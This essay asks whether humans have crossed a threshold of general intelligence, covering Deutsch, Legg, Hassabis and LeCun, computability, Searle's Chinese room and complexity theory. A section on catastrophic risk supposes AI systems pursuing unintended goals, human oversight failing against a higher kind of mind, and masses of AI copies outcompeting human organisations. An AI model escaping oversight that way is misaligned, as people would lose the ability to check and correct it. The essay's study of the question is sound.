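# Is there a threshold of general intelligence that humans have passed? Degrees of intelligence and the comparison of AI with people

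## What does it mean to say that humans have crossed a threshold of general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, as opposed to skill at one kind of task. A person who plays chess can also learn to cook, read a contract and find the way home from a strange town, which a chess program can't do. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing, like being an even number, or comes in degrees, like height. They also disagree about whether the term is just a loose name for a collection of abilities with no single underlying measure.

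Computer scientists took up the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute traces it to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. Psychologists had long used "general intelligence" more narrowly, for the tendency of people who do well on one set of cognitive questions to do well on others. Many attribute this tendency to a common "g factor". The g factor concerns differences between people, whereas the dispute here is mostly about what people have in common and whether other animals and machines have it too.

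In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun thinks people are bad at chess, because brains lack the memory to search through the possible moves, and he takes this as a sign of how specialised brains are. Hassabis was more impressed that humans invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He said that in theory a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

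### The claim in three parts

Hassabis's reply is close to a position that the following pages call the threshold claim. It has three parts, and they need separate arguments:

1. There is a line between minds that are general and minds that are not.
2. Humans are past it.
3. No further difference in kind lies above it.

Two minds differ in kind when one can do things the other cannot do at all, and only in degree when both can do the same things but one does them faster, with fewer resources or with fewer mistakes.

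The physicist David Deutsch accepts all three parts. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that if a greater mind's advantage were only speed and memory, people could make up the shortfall with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*). Hassabis's remarks commit him to the first two parts. He did not assert the third, though it could hardly be false if his remarks are true.

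One can consistently accept the first two parts and reject the third. Someone who knows that water has passed the melting point of ice, 0°C, can't infer from this whether there is another threshold higher up. There is one, at 100°C, where water boils. A mind could likewise cross the threshold of generality and still lack some capacity that only becomes available at a higher threshold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, come close to this position. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write of a "spark of generality" that separates humans from chimpanzees. They define superhuman AI as AI that has this spark and is also clearly better than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. The spark is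 therefore necessary for superhuman AI, but minds that have it can still differ greatly in intelligence. Their definitions leave open whether any of these differences are further differences in kind or only enormous differences of degree.

One can also accept all three parts of the threshold claim and still expect minds far more capable than ours. A comment headed *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that nearly all humans do, but that the brain's limited computing power and the mind's inability to rewrite its own instincts hold the property back. AI need not share those limits, so the commenter sees no reason for it to stall at human performance. The third part of the threshold claim rules out a difference in kind above us but doesn't limit differences of degree, though people often infer from it that minds can't be much more capable than ours.

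Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) dispute the second part in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, where they deny that humans are general at all. They distinguish two things people mean by the word. One is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as plan, move about and think in the abstract. The other is that humans can specialise in any given task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They call both circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it. That seems a fair complaint against anyone who draws the line by listing human skills. It has less force against Hassabis, who draws the line by what is computable. Against him they offer a different argument, about finite time, memory and attention.

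### Two rival views

On the continuous view, intelligence varies by degree and nothing special happens at the human level. The clearest proponents of this view are at Google DeepMind, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that extends past the human level. The underlying measure is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. At the top of the continuum is a theoretical agent that would outscore every other, but no computer could run it exactly, so real systems can only approach it. Because the scale is continuous, the paper does not need to specify the exact score at which general intelligence begins.

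Legg's and Hassabis's views may be compatible. A mind could be general in Hassabis's sense, able to learn anything computable given enough time, and still rank fairly low on Legg's scale because it learns slowly and forgets.

On the many-dimensional view, intelligence is a profile of abilities, and ranking profiles by a single number requires an arbitrary choice about how much each ability counts. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Kevin Kelly hold this view. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper by philosophers, also takes this view and predicts that AI will mix superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make.

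The continuous view and the many-dimensional view both deny that humans occupy a privileged spot, but they disagree about whether a crow and a language model, for example, can be ranked by intelligence. On the continuous view, one is more intelligent than the other, even if nobody can yet measure which, while on the many-dimensional view there may be no correct ranking. The two views are easy to confuse, partly because the same terms get used for both. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) credits a researcher named Levin with a "continuum perspective", then describes a space of many dimensions in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model each have their own region.

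Both sides can accept that minds are better at some things than others. Genewein and colleagues grant that two agents with similar overall scores can have very different strengths, and that progress on particular tasks may be uneven. The two sides disagree about whether the overall score means anything once we know an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Three things that people call "continuous"

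People use the word "continuous" to describe a quantity, its growth over time and its effects in the world, which causes a good deal of confusion. A quantity is continuous if it can take every value between its lowest and highest. Its growth is continuous if it rises without jumps. Its effects are continuous if a small change in the quantity always produces a small change in what happens.

A quantity can grow continuously and still have an abrupt effect. When a steady flame heats a pan of water, the temperature climbs through 97, 98 and 99°C and the water stays liquid. At 100°C it boils and starts turning into gas, even though the heat has been going in at the same rate all along and nobody has added an ingredient.

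Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. A chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. Adding uranium raises this average smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the physics of each collision stays the same. But each generation multiplies the neutron count by this average. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons would shrink to about 43 if the average were 0.99 and grow to about 21 billion if it were 1.01.

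A quantity can also rise suddenly on a continuous scale. Temperature is continuous, but a cool bath warms at once if someone pours in a kettle of boiling water. Similarly, a new training method might suddenly raise an AI system's score on a continuous scale.

Once these senses are separated, some popular arguments prove less than they seem to. If human ancestors' brains grew gradually, that is not evidence against a threshold, because a threshold is a claim about effects. Even if humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all, the cause may just be more of what chimpanzees already have. One can even hold that generality is all-or-nothing but appears when several gradually improving abilities each become good enough. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay by someone who expects AI to be very hard to make safe, takes the all-or-nothing view seriously. It models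 generality on a machine's ability to carry out any computation, which a system either has or lacks and which takes surprisingly little to achieve.

### Human level, and above it

Anyone who says that an AI system is at or above "human level" has to say which humans they mean. The human baseline, meaning the people in the comparison, could be median adults, experts, the best individual alive, or a team with tools. Writers in this field choose different baselines, often without making this clear to the reader.

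Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that does about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. In an interview that The Decoder summarised in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

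Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, does not qualify however well it plays, because it does nothing else. The human baseline varies here too. Yudkowsky and Soares require that neither individual humans nor real-world groups can compete at all in any domain of practical importance. Genewein and colleagues mean at least a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time.

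The threshold of general intelligence is different from all of these baselines. A ten-year-old has passed it, if it exists, but is much worse than the median adult at most paid work. A machine might conceivably beat the median adult at many tasks only by practicing each one, without being generally intelligent.

### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

Much of this debate stems from the fear that AI systems will come to pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to stop them. If no kind of intelligence is higher than the human kind, a stronger AI would be faster and have a better memory, but people could in principle follow anything it worked out, given enough time and paper. Overseers could slow it down, ask for every step and assign more people to check its work. If a higher kind is possible, such oversight may fail at some point. The training that brought a system to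 human level could also take it further, perhaps before its makers noticed.

The comparison of AI to a faster colleague is less reassuring than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues consider a future in which individual AI systems level off near human ability while computing power keeps growing. Developers could then run millions of copies, which might form organisations that outperform any human one, even if no single copy were a genius. The paper leaves open which kinds of problem this would work for. But the scenario is compatible with the threshold claim, so someone who accepts all three parts of the claim still has to worry about the speed and number of AI systems. The third part, if true, offers some hope that people could check the AI's work, but they might not have enough time to do it.

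The people most worried about AI put less weight on thresholds than one might expect. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument that AI threatens human extinction requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. They think thresholds affect how much warning there will be. The worry also remains if intelligence has many dimensions. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, allows that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in a few specific ways. Chimpanzees still survive because humans let them, and one can see the problem with being in that position without ranking minds.

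### Judging from below

Humans are in an awkward position to judge whether any level of intelligence lies above their own. The objection is that a mind cannot fully grasp consequences beyond its own level. Deutsch quotes a version of it in order to reject it, which says that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, so perhaps some aspects of reality are beyond human brains too. No one can settle this with an example, because anyone who could set out such a consequence in full would have grasped it.

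A reply in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies the objection to the writer's own childhood. In kindergarten, the writer knew enough arithmetic to learn to manipulate the symbols of elementary logic. But no one could have meaningfully explained to that child what group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child could have carried out each operation without knowing what any of it was for, but later grew up and learned it.

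Whether this objection succeeds depends on what limits the less capable mind. If it is short of time, memory and background, teaching and tools can close the gap and the third part of the threshold claim survives, but they can't close it if that mind cannot form the concepts at all. The answer may also depend on the task, since predicting a result is harder than understanding it afterwards. A chess beginner is unlikely to guess a grandmaster's next move, but can often understand it once the grandmaster explains it, and can certainly tell who won the game.

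## Why might human minds be universal?

The best argument for a threshold of general intelligence starts with the theory of computation, where mathematicians have found this kind of threshold among machines. Some simple machines fall below it. Ordinary computers are above it, and any of them can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. David Deutsch thinks human minds have crossed a similar threshold.

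### A machine that checks brackets

A string of brackets such as (()()) is balanced if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string, as in algebra. The string (() is not balanced, because one bracket never closes. Suppose we want a machine that reads a string from left to right, one bracket at a time, and reports at the end whether the string is balanced.

The simplest kind of machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked, and what it does next depends only on which. Suppose a machine with 1,000 states has to tell whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket is closed. We feed it 1,000 opening brackets and write down its state at the start and after each one. This gives us 1,001 entries but only 1,000 possible states, so at least two entries must match. Suppose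 the machine was in the same state after 400 brackets as after 700. If we add 400 closing brackets in each case, the first string is balanced, but the second still has 300 brackets open. The machine gives the same answer to both, because it was in the same state and then read the same thing, so one of its answers is wrong. A machine with a million states fails in the same way when the brackets are nested more deeply.

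Now suppose the machine has a counter with no upper limit. It adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. This machine needs only a few states to handle any depth of nesting. It differs in kind from the first machine, which could not do the same with any fixed number of extra states.

A machine with a single counter can't handle round and square brackets mixed together. Adding parts lets it solve more problems, but after surprisingly few additions, further parts don't open up new ones. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with a fixed list of rules and an unlimited paper tape, on which it can write symbols and read them back. More tapes or faster parts would save time, but they wouldn't let it compute anything new. Marvin Minsky later proved that a machine with just two counters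 can compute everything a Turing machine can, provided the input is first coded as a suitable number.

The ladder stops because these machines can imitate each other. Turing showed that one machine, called a universal machine, can read a description of any other from its tape and follow it step by step. If two machines can each imitate the other, they can compute the same things and differ only in how much time and tape they use. Some problems are beyond all of them, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Most computer scientists accept that no stronger kind of step-by-step procedure exists. Nobody has proved this, but every serious attempt to define one has produced a procedure that can solve only the problems these machines can.

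### From computers to brains

Deutsch's essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in as much detail as one likes, anything that the laws of physics require an object to do. The brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does. Artificial general intelligence must therefore be possible.

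Anything a superhuman AI did would be a computation, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation by following the rules. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, therefore thinks that human brains could differ from an AI only in speed and memory.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might have brains specially adapted to concepts that ours can't hold. Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, that any such special part would still exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain. He argued that a device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so if someone lacked the part for mathematical insight, a surgeon could in principle implant such a device.

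### Universal explainers

Universal computation can't be what makes people special, because the chip in a modern washing machine has it too. Deutsch used this example in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker. Manufacturers once built custom circuits for washing machines, until universal chips became so cheap that it was easier to program one. The chip can run any program, but it comes with almost no knowledge built in.

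The other half of Deutsch's argument concerns software. He thinks people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. In his view, they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Explaining is more than extrapolating from the past. Someone who had only seen years beginning with 19 might expect the next one to begin that way too, and would be wrong on 1 January 2000, whereas someone who understood the calendar would not. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of "Creative Blocks", includes the fair objection that a statistical method would get the date right if it had also learned how numbers work. The example may therefore only show that too little data leads to bad predictions.

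Deutsch points out in his conversation with Pinker that nobody in 1900 would have listed the properties of uranium among the knowledge needed to generate plenty of electricity in 2000. A machine whose builders had made it unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. A general mind therefore can't work from a list of permitted topics, since nobody knows in advance which ones it will need.

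In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch expects this ability to arrive in one jump, as universality did in computers. He thinks a chatbot could keep getting better at imitating people without coming any closer to thinking. In his view, a machine that made the jump would be a person, with a person's rights, and any later improvements would be in speed and memory. He is more tentative about this than his followers sometimes are. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes his remark that intermediate levels of universality are conceivable, though he knows of no plausible argument for them.

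Deutsch is much less tentative about levels above ours. He writes that if some things were explicable only to superhumans, we might as well go back to explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone. But the myth is a bad explanation, and this doesn't seem to answer Rees's suggestion that there may be good explanations people can't reach. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, yet there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees don't explain anything at all, so they aren't a lesser version of us, but that assumes explaining has no higher levels.

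Patel objected that people differ in ability. He cited a survey in which over a fifth of American adults couldn't do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn to understand it. He thought they lacked software, such as the habits and interests of a scientific culture, and compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work. He said even an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its neurons to carry the right program, which would mean that apes already have adequate hardware.

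### What the claim rules out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three forms of superintelligence, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), helps to show what is at stake:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group.
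- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

The threshold claim is compatible with speed and collective superintelligence. It rules out quality superintelligence if "vastly smarter" means having thoughts that people couldn't have with any amount of time and help. Deutsch rejects the worry that such a mind would be as far above humans as humans are above insects.

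The threshold view counts some of what people would ordinarily call quality of thought as speed. Suppose one mathematician sees at once which approach to a problem will work, and another has to try a thousand. The first is smarter in any normal sense, but on the threshold view she has only saved time, because her colleague eventually finds the same approach.

### Computing and understanding

With the steps written out, Deutsch's hardware argument can look as if it proves more than it does:

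1. All thinking is computation.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can carry out the thinking of any other mind.
4. So a person can understand anything that any other mind can understand.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 also assumes that whoever carries out a computation understands what it is about, which there are good reasons to doubt. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. One of the replies in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies this to Deutsch's argument, saying that if a person simulated a greater mind on paper, the understanding would belong to the whole system of person and paper, and the person would only be doing the clerical work.

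Another commenter there gives the example of the Ackermann function, which has simple rules but grows extremely fast. With unlimited paper and time, he could compute its value for 5 and 5, which has far more digits than the universe has atoms. But he doesn't think he would understand the result, in the sense of being able to fit it into a picture of the world or draw conclusions from it. He also says he understands plenty of things without having computed them.

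Deutsch doesn't claim that computing is understanding, so he argues separately that people can explain everything explicable. Universal computation can't support that argument. The Deep Dish's sympathetic *Book review: The Beginning of Infinity* calls computational universality "necessary but not sufficient" and points out that a Game Boy could run any program too. The evidence for Deutsch's claim about explanation is mostly that science has gone very well so far and hasn't run into anything that it clearly could never explain. That is evidence, but it covers only a few centuries, and people chose most of the problems.

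Deutsch could reply that nobody has to simulate a greater mind on paper, because we could add the extra memory and speed to our own brains. The commenter who describes the clerk accepts that an enlarged version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubts that it could explain what it knew to him as he is now. And if an ape could become a person by having its neurons rewired, then being upgradable doesn't set us apart from apes. Deutsch can say that the ape needs a new program while we need only more hardware. The main question is whether our program could understand anything if it had enough memory and speed, and neither physics nor the theory of computation answers it.

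### What could a superintelligence do that humanity never could?

Another argument for universality doesn't depend on computation theory. Humans can fly, launch rockets and talk to each other across oceans. Chimpanzees will never do any of these unless they evolve into something else. The challenge is to name something similarly useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation never could, even with the lifetime of the universe to work on it. People could plausibly manage most of the usual suggestions, such as curing diseases or proving hard theorems, in a few more centuries. A superintelligence would then differ from us in efficiency, rather than in what it could ever achieve, which is where we differ from chimpanzees.

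The challenge is about civilisations, so it doesn't matter that few individuals could design a rocket. It also has to exclude solutions that humanity reaches by building a human-level AI, since otherwise anything the AI did would count as a human achievement.

Go is perhaps the best counterexample. Sometimes the only reason anyone can give for why one move is better than another is that AlphaGo prefers it. Similarly, if a system made near-perfect investments by combining millions of facts, people could use its results, but the reasons might be too complicated for anyone to hold in their head. Even someone who accepts the argument from rockets should worry about this. A larger working memory might let an AI form concepts that don't fit into a human brain, and if a solution required those concepts, more time wouldn't obviously help people find it.

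Another reply is that our examples are limited to problems we can describe. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, reportedly has no words for exact numbers, so its speakers couldn't state Fermat's Last Theorem in the language as it stands. Perhaps our languages have similar gaps. Defenders of universality say that we can add words to a language, and that we can describe plenty of problems we can't solve. They would expect us to be able to describe at least a few of the problems that were permanently beyond us, if there were any. This seems reasonable, but being able to describe a problem doesn't guarantee that we'll ever solve it.

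If there is a threshold of general intelligence, we should expect the first species to build a civilisation to be only just past it. If the threshold were much lower, an earlier species would have crossed it and built a civilisation before us. It would therefore not be a suspicious coincidence for the threshold to lie so close to human intelligence. The same argument would equally explain why humans are barely good enough at a skill that has no upper threshold.

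### Is general intelligence a single algorithm?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis says he thinks general intelligence is a particular algorithm. Besides the comparison with universal computation, he draws an analogy with probability theory. A few reasonable requirements on how to reason under uncertainty are enough to fix the rules of probability, so every reasoner that meets them ends up with the same rules. There might likewise be just one way to be generally intelligent, with humans as the first example.

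The algorithm, as Ruthenis describes it, builds new concepts and makes plans with them. People cope with complicated things by grouping them, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. The market follows different rules from the individual traders, and people learn those rules too. Ruthenis infers that people could understand any system, using pencil and paper when their memory runs out. This inference takes the same step from computing to understanding, though he at least offers a mechanism for it.

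Ruthenis also says that universal computation is only a prerequisite, because a mind might be able to represent a new concept without knowing what to do with it. To illustrate the missing ability, he imagines someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses. You tell them the rules and give them an hour to think before they play against a machine that moves at random. They will probably work out that the centre square is a good one to take, and win most games, without any practice. He thinks other animals need to try things out, or at least have their inborn sense of reward engaged, before they can learn what to do.

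A mind with the algorithm wouldn't immediately be powerful. Humans with modern-sized brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. Minds that have the algorithm can also differ in their working memory and in how often and how skilfully they use the algorithm.

There are two good replies to this. One accepts that universality is all-or-nothing but argues that its causes are gradual. A system's rules of thumb might become steadily more general and complex until it can learn anything, and crossing that threshold need not cause a dramatic change. Ruthenis expects a sharp change anyway, because a mind that can build on its own concepts no longer has to wait for feedback from the world. His critics point out that AI already speeds up AI research, and that it isn't clear why this new feedback loop should be much stronger than the existing ones.

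The other reply is that animals may already run the same algorithm with fewer resources. They remember, experiment and form some abstractions, but they have no language through which to inherit others' discoveries. The noughts and crosses example can't rule this out, since nobody can explain the rules to an animal that lacks language. Programmers have also been combining universal computers with general planning methods for decades, and most of the progress has come from elsewhere. Ruthenis answers that if language didn't require a special algorithm, more species would have developed a sophisticated culture. He may be right that something started humans on that path, but it could have been a small advantage that culture then amplified.

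### How would anyone recognise it?

Ruthenis admits that a weak general intelligence would be hard to tell apart from a system that has learned a huge number of patterns. One could test this by training an AI only on what people knew before a certain date and seeing whether it makes later discoveries. If the gap is a year or two, it might succeed just by combining existing ideas that no single person knew all of. If the gap is eighty years, most humans would fail too, even though they are supposed to be generally intelligent.

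Deutsch doesn't think a standard test of general intelligence is possible, because a thinking being can choose its own goals, and may choose not to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about this at an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025, which Deutsch joined by video from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*. Altman described a future model, GPT-8, that still looked like a language model producing text but had solved quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could explain how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him the model was generally intelligent, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*.

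Deutsch cares more about the explanation than the physics. In *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences from their stories, and that thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations. But a language model trained on physicists' memoirs could probably tell a convincing story about a discovery whether or not it was true, so one would have to check the story against records of what the system did. Windows Central also objected that solving quantum gravity wouldn't show mastery of anything else. That objection has less force against Deutsch, who counts the ability to create new explanations as general intelligence and doesn't require mastery of many subjects. An AI that failed Altman's test could still be generally intelligent, since no human has solved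 quantum gravity either.

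## Does universality still matter when time and memory are limited?

Universality assumes unlimited time and memory, which no person or AI system will ever have. On the threshold view, limits on time and memory create only differences of degree. But a large enough difference can determine whether anyone ever finishes a task, so we need to know how large the differences are.

### Producing one word by hand

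A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get each token, a computer combines the text so far with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. This work is almost all multiplication and addition, which a patient person can also do.

Take Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI previewed in October 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, but only about 49 billion are active for any one token, as Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported. Each active parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 98 billion operations. A person who did one operation a second and never slept would need about 3,100 years. (The Austrian site news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion active parameters for the version that Mistral released later that month, which would make it 3,300 years.)

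A short answer of 300 tokens would take over 900,000 years, about three times as long as our species has existed. If the person first wrote out all one trillion parameters, with 500 on each side of a sheet, the stack of paper would be about 100 km high. Even if she made only one mistake in every million operations, she would make 98,000 mistakes on the first token.

More people would help. If the world's eight billion people shared the work of calculating one token, each would have about 12 operations to do, so in theory they could finish the calculation in seconds. In practice, nearly everyone would spend the time waiting, because each stage needs the results of the one before.

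None of this refutes universality, since Deutsch never said that the work would be quick. But a person can do whatever the model does only in principle. Work that a computer does in a fraction of a second would take a person far too long to be practical.

### Would the person understand the answer?

Suppose the model is answering a chemistry question in Chinese, and the person knows neither chemistry nor Chinese. After 900,000 years of doing every step herself, she has a few lines of Chinese characters that she can't read.

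She is in the same position as the man with the rule book in Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Searle used it to argue that a computer couldn't understand a language just by running the right program. The man has everything a computer running the same program would have, and he doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't either.

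The main reply, called the systems reply, is that the man and his rule book may together understand Chinese, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Some critics think that the man's head would then contain two minds, and that the English-speaking one would have no access to what the other knew.

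Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but this hardly matters for the universality argument, because both sides accept that the man following the rules doesn't understand Chinese. If a person carried out a greater mind's thinking by hand, either nobody would understand it or something other than the person would.

The person with the parameters could do better by studying the calculation as well as carrying it out. She might notice that some numbers always rise together and try to work out what they stand for. This research depends on good guesses. Deutsch thinks universal explainers can make them, but being able to multiply and add doesn't guarantee that she will.

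### Problems that faster computers barely help with

A computer removes the 3,100-year wait. Other problems remain hopeless on any computer, even though a simple method is certain to solve them eventually.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some differences in the computational resources tasks require are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind. His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

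Computer scientists ask how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method that children learn at school takes about *n*² steps. This growth is polynomial, meaning that it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Suppose instead that someone wants to divide *n* suitcases between two lorries so that both carry exactly the same weight. Each suitcase can go in either lorry, so there are 2ⁿ ways to load them, and trying them all takes at least that many steps. This growth is exponential, because the number of possible loadings doubles with each extra suitcase.

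Here is how long both would take for a person who does one step a second and a computer that does a billion:

| *n* | *n*² steps by hand | *n*² steps by computer | 2ⁿ steps by hand | 2ⁿ steps by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 seconds | 0.1 millionths of a second | 17 minutes | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 2.5 millionths of a second | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 10 millionths of a second | 40,000 billion billion years | 40 trillion years |

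If the computer were a thousand times faster, it could multiply numbers with about 32 times as many digits in the same time. But it could handle only about ten more suitcases, because each one doubles the work, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

The line between polynomial and exponential is a useful but imperfect guide to what is feasible. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, although the first is exponential and the second polynomial. But such extreme cases are rare. Polynomial methods have usually turned out to be usable, and exponential ones usually haven't. Also, the same problems can be solved in polynomial time on almost any design of computer, with the possible exception of quantum computers.

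Aaronson takes an example from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose we want to know whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols. If we write proofs in 0s and 1s, a computer can try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length and check whether any is a proof. Any universal machine can run this search, but the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search finishes.

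Limits on time and memory are a serious objection to relying heavily on universality. When a universal machine is certain to solve a problem, it is often because it can try every possibility. Universality doesn't explain how a mathematician can prove a theorem in a week.

The same limits apply to superhuman AI, however. Ordinary computers can simulate each other with only a polynomial increase in running time, so if loading the lorries takes exponential time on one, it does on all. An AI with a million times our computing power could try every loading for about 20 more suitcases than we could. To do much better, it would need a better method. Nobody has found one that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and nearly all complexity theorists assume that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

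A better method can therefore help far more than a faster brain. Deutsch would count such a method as knowledge, which people could discover or learn from someone else. That seems right if the method fits on a page. Checking that someone else's loading balances is even easier, because one only has to weigh the two lorries.

### Predictors of a fixed size

In these examples, a person with enough time would eventually get the answer. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a theorem about cases where unlimited time isn't enough. He considered predictors, which are programs that see the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and have to guess what comes next. He gave them unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake.

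He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The sequence 010101... has low complexity, because a short program can print it forever. A sequence that starts with a million coin tosses before settling into a simple pattern has high complexity, because the program has to contain the results of the tosses. This measure is called Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and it applies to predictors too, since they are programs.

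Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be at least about that complex. For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses the previous symbol. The sequence then starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second symbol is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010..., a simple sequence that this predictor always gets wrong.

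A predictor that recognises repeating patterns would be better, but it too has a contrary sequence, which a program can generate by running the predictor and flipping each answer. The contrary sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, its contrary sequence must be more complex than that, so the predictor must be at least roughly that complex itself.

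This means that a larger mind could learn some patterns from observation that a smaller mind of fixed size never would, however long it looked. That looks like the difference in kind that the threshold claim rules out. Deutsch could answer that someone might give the smaller mind the larger one's program, which it could then run with pencil and paper. But being able to run the program doesn't give the smaller mind a way to find it, and Legg showed that learning some sequences requires information that nobody can get by watching the sequence alone.

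The theorem has an important limit, which Legg also proved. He described a small predictor that learns every sequence whose symbols can be computed within a time limit that doubles with each symbol. It tries all short programs, keeps those that match the sequence so far and predicts whatever the first of them gives next. As it sees more of the sequence, it allows longer programs and more time. With unlimited time, a small mind can therefore learn nearly anything it might meet in practice, and hardly anything could compute the patterns it can't learn. This supports the threshold claim, but such a simple predictor is extremely slow, needing up to about 10⁶⁰ steps to guess the next symbol after seeing 100.

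A mind with limited time is worse off. Legg noted that similar results hold when the measure of complexity includes computing time, because flipping an answer takes almost no computation. If someone takes a second to make each guess, a machine that could run a copy of her mind at the same speed could always output the opposite of her guess. The resulting sequence would take fairly little computation to produce, and she would never learn to predict it by thinking in the same way.

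It isn't clear how much this matters for people. Brains contain a huge amount of information, and people get more from books, experiments and each other, so a human mind isn't a small program or a fixed one. The theorem shows that there is always more to learn than a given mind can learn from observation, but it doesn't show that the problems we care about are close to the human limit.

### What Hassabis and LeCun disagree about

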